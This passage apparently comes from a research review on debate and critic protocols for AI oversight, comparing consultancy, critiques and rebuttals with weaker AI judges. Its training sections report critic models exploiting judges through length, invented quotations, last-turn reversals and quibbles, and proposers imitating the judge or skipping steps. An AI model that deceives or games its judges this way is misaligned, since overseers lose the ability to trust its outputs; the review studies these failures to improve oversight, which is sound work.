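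Adding a second consultant did not help in the same way. In two of the code pairings, another copy of the proposer wrote and defended its own answer. The judge's score rose by 2.1 points in the larger Qwen pairing, which could be chance, and fell by 5.6 in the smaller one. In double consultancy with a hidden story, the two advocates always defend opposing answers, but a second consultant who chooses freely may make the same mistake as the first and never point it out.

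Further argument after the critique made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairings, when judges saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement, they reached the same verdict as with the full exchange in 94% to 99% of cases. For labelling a single answer, one critique worked as well as a longer exchange and required fewer resources.

### Why the critic helped some judges and not others

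Critics helped in only three pairings, even though the models in every pairing were better at checking answers than at producing them. To help, the critic also had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two pairings the critic had little or no advantage, with the gpt-oss critic scoring slightly below its judge and the smaller Qwen critic 0.7 points above.

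The judge also had to check what the critic said. Judges in the successful pairings nearly always worked through the problem themselves (last column of the table). The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of its correct verdicts when it heard only the proposer, but in 31% when it also heard a critic. With a critic present, it mostly summarised the two speakers and chose between them.

Elasky and colleagues give an example of a critique that worked. The task was to construct a tree, a branching diagram with n points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given total s. The proposer's program rejected a total only if it was smaller than n. Without a critic, the judge retraced the examples supplied with the problem and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the total can never be less than 2n − 1. With three points the minimum is 5, so a total of 3 is impossible, but the program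 would allow it. The judge could check this small claim without solving the problem. It worked out the minimum for itself, tried the case and rejected the program.

In another case the critic was right, but the judge still got it wrong. The critic said that a program failed when n was zero. The gpt-oss judge drew up a table listing a special rule for zero that the program did not have, and dismissed the objection with high confidence.

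The two conditions fit the data, but with only five pairings they are still a hypothesis. Each pairing also met both conditions or neither, so the experiment cannot show which matters more. In June 2026 the researchers added three pairings on mathematics and found that the critic improved on consultancy in two of them. In one of those two, gpt-oss, the judge scored 0.68 with consultancy, 0.75 with the critic, and 0.75 when it saw only the answer, with no speeches. The critic there only undid the damage done by the proposer's self-defence.

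The judges who benefited may also have trusted their critics too much. On code, the larger Qwen judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong about hard questions, so some of this drop would have happened anyway. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges often simply approved the critic's verdict, despite instructions to check it and although most of them did some work of their own. The judge and critic in every pairing also came from the same model family, so they may miss the same errors.

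### When the judge cannot see the source

No text was hidden from these judges, so the result does not settle how much a critic would help when the judge cannot read the source. The two conditions would apply differently there. A critic who has read a story will almost always know more about it than a judge who hasn't, but the judge would find it harder to check the critic's claims. The judge of the tree program could try three points and see the failure, whereas the judge of a story can confirm that a quotation is genuine but not that it means what the critic says.

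The larger advantage probably explains why debate's lead over consultancy has been widest for AI judges who could not read the source. In "The Cool War", an opponent could have used its first speech to quote the Cubans' complaint about being framed, which eleven rounds of questioning failed to bring out.

An opponent who overlooks the complaint would not help, and might do harm if the judge took its silence as a sign that no such passage existed. In almost half of the mistaken debates that Michael and colleagues reviewed, the advocate for the right answer had failed to present important evidence. Debates between copies of GPT-4 were no more accurate than consultancies with GPT-4. An opponent is more likely to overlook a passage the consultant left out if both are copies of the same model. If the consultant failed to see why the passage mattered, its copy may well fail too.

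When the judge cannot check the sources, a critic that is free to agree creates another problem. The judge can learn from its approval only if the critic has searched for objections and would report any it found. An opponent assigned to a fixed side has an incentive to search, but it also has an incentive to object to a correct answer. Verified quotes would limit only the objections it can invent.

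### Whether the benefit survives training

The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments followed instructions and received no reward for winning. If developers trained a model on a judge's verdicts, both sides would be under pressure to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues tested this in their 2026 experiment. A mathematics model trained on a weaker judge's approval had first improved and then got worse, so they repeated the training with a critic. A single model learned both roles, and the judge voted eight times on each solution. The proposer's reward was the share of votes accepting the solution, and the critic's was the share rejecting it, so the critic gained by getting a solution rejected whether or not it was correct.

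With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when training used an answer key. The critic thus closed about 45% of the gap between the latter two. Accuracy and the judge's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones also held up for much longer with a critic. This matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

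The proposer's behaviour also changed. When trained without a critic, it learned to insert remarks that imitated the judge or an imaginary critic. These remarks appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. With a real critic it stopped doing this, but it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, but the limit also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. They think debate training will probably lead to exploitation of the judge unless developers impose some restriction like this. Instructions alone did not prevent it. One version told the critic to confirm correct solutions and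 warned that misleading the judge was a failure, but late in training the critic rarely conceded anything. It learned to point out steps that the proposer had really skipped, but also to quibble about the wording of problems.

Another team saw the same tendency in 2026 without strict limits on the critic. They trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on school competition problems, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The proposer became more accurate with a critic than without one, but the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In the longer version of the exchange, the critic learned to call a solution correct in its first turn and wrong in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. Accuracy still rose, perhaps because a correct solution remained the proposer's best chance even though the judge rejected most of them. The comparison used one run of each protocol,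 and the difference between them disappeared with a stronger judge. Kenton and colleagues add that the model had largely mastered its problems before training began, so it had little room to improve.

Rebuttals had added nothing when judges labelled finished answers, but they helped when Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. The critic then learned to bluff, inventing quotations from the solution and claiming that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. When the proposer could answer, the judge returned to the mathematics, and accuracy came close to the level reached with the normal judge and a single critique. The proposer's replies were not well argued, and included text in capitals and accusations against the critic. Rebuttals may have added nothing in the earlier case because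 an untrained critic who is free to agree has little reason to bluff.

A critic rewarded for the truth could avoid some of these problems, but it is hard to train. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with an answer key, and it learned to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn what persuaded it.

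Researchers disagree about whether the critic has to be trained. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a fixed critic was no better than none, and concluded that the two sides must learn together. The research group Arcadia Alignment got a different result using best-of-N selection instead of training. For each of 28 questions, it had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, then selected those that did best with a weaker judge. On programming problems and formal proofs, selecting solutions by the judge's approval alone lowered their accuracy. Adding a critic countered this, but selecting the most damaging critiques made no further measurable difference. Adding a rebuttal helped on programs and grid puzzles but hurt on proofs.

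The two findings may both be right, because training can teach a model a trick that works against any fixed critic, while selection can only pick from what the model already writes. The Arcadia experiment was also too small to detect a modest benefit from a stronger critic. The judge could read the whole problem in all three of these 2026 experiments. For a judge who cannot read the source, the evidence on training is still the four-point gain that Arnesen and colleagues obtained with an 8-billion-parameter model in 2024.
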